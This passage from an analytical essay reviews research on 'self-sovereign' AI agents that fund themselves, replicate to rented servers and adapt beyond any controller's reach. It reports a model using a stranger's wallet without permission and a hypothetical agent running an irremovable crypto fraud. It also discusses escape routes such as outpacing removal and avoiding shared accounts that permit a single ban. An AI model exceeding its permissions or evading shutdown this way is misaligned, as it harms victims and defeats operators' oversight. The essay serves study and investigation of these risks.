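2. **Self-funding.** The agent expects to earn at least as much as it spends on its model, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. Whoever controls its server or accounts can still shut it down.
3. **Replicating.** The agent rents new servers and copies itself to them, along with its keys and memory. It persists if it starts new copies faster than others remove them.
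4. **Adaptive.** The agent also changes its strategies and code when platforms change their rules. No single company or administrator can direct it any longer.

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for an uncontrollable agent already exist, including cryptocurrency wallets, hosting firms that accept cryptocurrency, and models that can write and deploy software. Developers also have a commercial motive, since an agent that can move between platforms is less likely to lose its income when one of them bans it. Others might release an uncontrollable agent as an experiment. Laws and cloud companies could make such agents rarer, but Qu and colleagues doubt they could prevent them all. That seems right if the technology works, because one willing person would be enough to launch an agent.

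Evidence for self-sovereign agents is still thin, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists. As evidence of self-funding, they cite a developer's report that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose maker puts its running cost at about $1 an hour, or about $168 a week. If the blogging agent had cost that much to run, it would have had about $32 left for everything else. The figures come from different systems, but they show why revenue alone can't establish that an agent covers its costs.

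Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence of what an agent could earn now.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of replication than for the whole process. Allen and colleagues report that models have created live copies of themselves on the same machine. In the tests they cite, models could not copy themselves to outside servers, partly because they struggled with identity checks. Those tests date from 2025, so newer models might succeed.

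The replication stage also depends on whether the copies can fail together. Suppose an agent starts five copies a week and hosting firms remove three, leaving 40 more copies after 20 weeks. If all of them rent their model through one account, the vendor can stop them with a single ban. A shared wallet creates the same weakness, because the developer can empty it.

Investigators could also trace an agent to its developer through payments. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which the copies share a wallet with their developer or send the developer part of their surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent copies because developers can profit from them. Investigators could follow the payments even after the developer had lost control of the agent, but there would be no payments to follow if the developer took no money.

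Qu and colleagues consider only agents whose developers set a fixed top-level objective, such as earning money or staying in operation, so even the most advanced agent in their account doesn't choose its own goal. An investigator would therefore want to know who wrote the objective, even if that person could no longer stop the agent.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents whose owners have died, describes a hypothetical agent that keeps its keys in a trusted execution environment (TEE), earns money and buys its own computing. If it goes bankrupt, anybody can revive it by sending money. The paper argues that responsibility for the agent is spread among model providers, chip makers, computing networks and token holders, and that none of them can stop it. This overstates the agent's independence. Each host can switch off its own machine and each vendor can refuse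 to serve the agent, so it survives only while enough others continue to supply what it needs.

Suzuki's small working system, an agent on a test network, shows how far current practice is from a self-supporting agent. Suzuki gave the agent an account that no private key can spend from. A Solana program deducts 10,000 lamports (Solana's smallest unit of currency) for each step the agent takes, and rejects further steps once the balance has fallen to 10 million. The operator put in 12 million lamports, enough for 200 steps. The agent took 168 steps and earned nothing.

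### What cryptocurrency makes harder to stop

Marino and Juels are more concerned with the harm an agent could do than with whether it can support itself. They imagine an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent creates a pyramid scheme in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that may be impossible to alter or remove. Victims cannot reverse their payments. Even if the operator shuts the agent down, the contract can keep taking money from new victims.

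People have already created fraudulent contracts that nobody can remove, but an agent launching one on its own initiative is hypothetical. The example still shows why proof that an operator can stop an agent may be of limited comfort, since it doesn't establish that the operator can stop everything the agent has started.

Marino and Juels also write that blockchain "accounts can never be frozen". That is broadly true of ether in an ordinary account, but their paper acknowledges that stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, exchanges can block withdrawals, and companies that run custodial wallets can control what their customers spend. To use its money freely, an agent would have to avoid all of these companies or find ones that enforce their rules poorly.

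Juels also edited the IC3 survey, and the two works are compatible. A wallet doesn't free an agent from its operator, but if an agent had already escaped by other means, a wallet could make it harder to cut off its money. Marino and Juels therefore want developers to set spending limits and test agents for harmful behaviour before giving them access to cryptocurrency.

### Crediting an agent with a person's choice

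Truth Terminal shows how a mistaken claim of independence can spread. Ayrey, the bot's operator, disclosed in October 2024 that he controlled its wallet. Hu and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2025 that the bot "independently manages" its wallet, and Qu and colleagues later cited the bot as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. Both papers rely on the same bot, so they are not separate evidence that such agents exist.

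Crediting an agent with its operator's decisions can exaggerate what models are able to do. Suppose an agent appears to support itself, earning $1,000 a month and costing $600 to run. If its operator secretly chose the trades that brought in $500, the model earned only the other $500 and would run out of money without help.

A false claim of autonomy can also mislead investors. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust these agents because "private keys are held by agents, not humans", so nobody will suddenly sell the agent's tokens. But an operator who has a copy of the key can sell the agent's holdings and say that the model decided to sell.

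Blaming the agent can protect the operator from legal claims too. Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status so that courts could fine them or order them to pay compensation. They warn that full legal personhood could become a "liability shield" for people who deliberately use agents to cause harm. They would rather let authorities freeze or seize an agent's money, while keeping anyone who materially helped to deploy the agent or benefited from it liable. A victim could then still have a remedy after a mistake about who chose a payment, provided the authorities could reach the money or one of those people.

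### Assuming a person behind every action

Blaming a person for something an agent did on its own can hide a fault in the model. OpenAI's logs showed that its research model had used a stranger's wallet on Sepolia without permission. Without those logs, a manager who found the transaction might have suspected an engineer. The company could then have punished an innocent person and left the model with the same access, and the model might have done the same thing again wherever the company ran it.

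This error also distorts records of how often agents cause harm. Marino and Juels warn that pseudonymous addresses make it hard to tell agents' activity from people's, and therefore to measure the harm agents do. If investigators record a human culprit whenever the evidence is unclear, their statistics will undercount the incidents caused by models.

The Sepolia case is good evidence that a model can exceed its instructions, but not that it can escape its operator's control. Nothing in the public account suggests that OpenAI could not have stopped the model if the company had noticed what it was doing. To establish that another agent exceeded its instructions, an investigator would need the instructions and permissions in force at the time, and logs showing that neither a person nor an outsider's message prompted the action.

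Investigators can reduce both errors by treating control and decisions differently when evidence is missing. They can reasonably presume that an operator can redirect or stop an agent, absent evidence to the contrary, because agents usually depend on servers, accounts or keys that somebody controls. They can't presume that the operator made each decision, because an operator who can stop an agent may not have chosen a particular payment.

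An operator can also take precautions before anyone knows whether a model or a person made the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that a model made a harmful payment and a 70% chance that a person did. If the model did, there is a 40% chance that it will cause another $50,000 loss before the investigation ends. The expected loss from leaving it running is $6,000 (0.3 × 0.4 × $50,000), so a pause that costs $2,000 is worthwhile even though a person is more likely to be responsible. A 70% chance would be a much weaker basis for publicly accusing someone, because about three in ten accusations on such evidence would blame a person for a model's choice.
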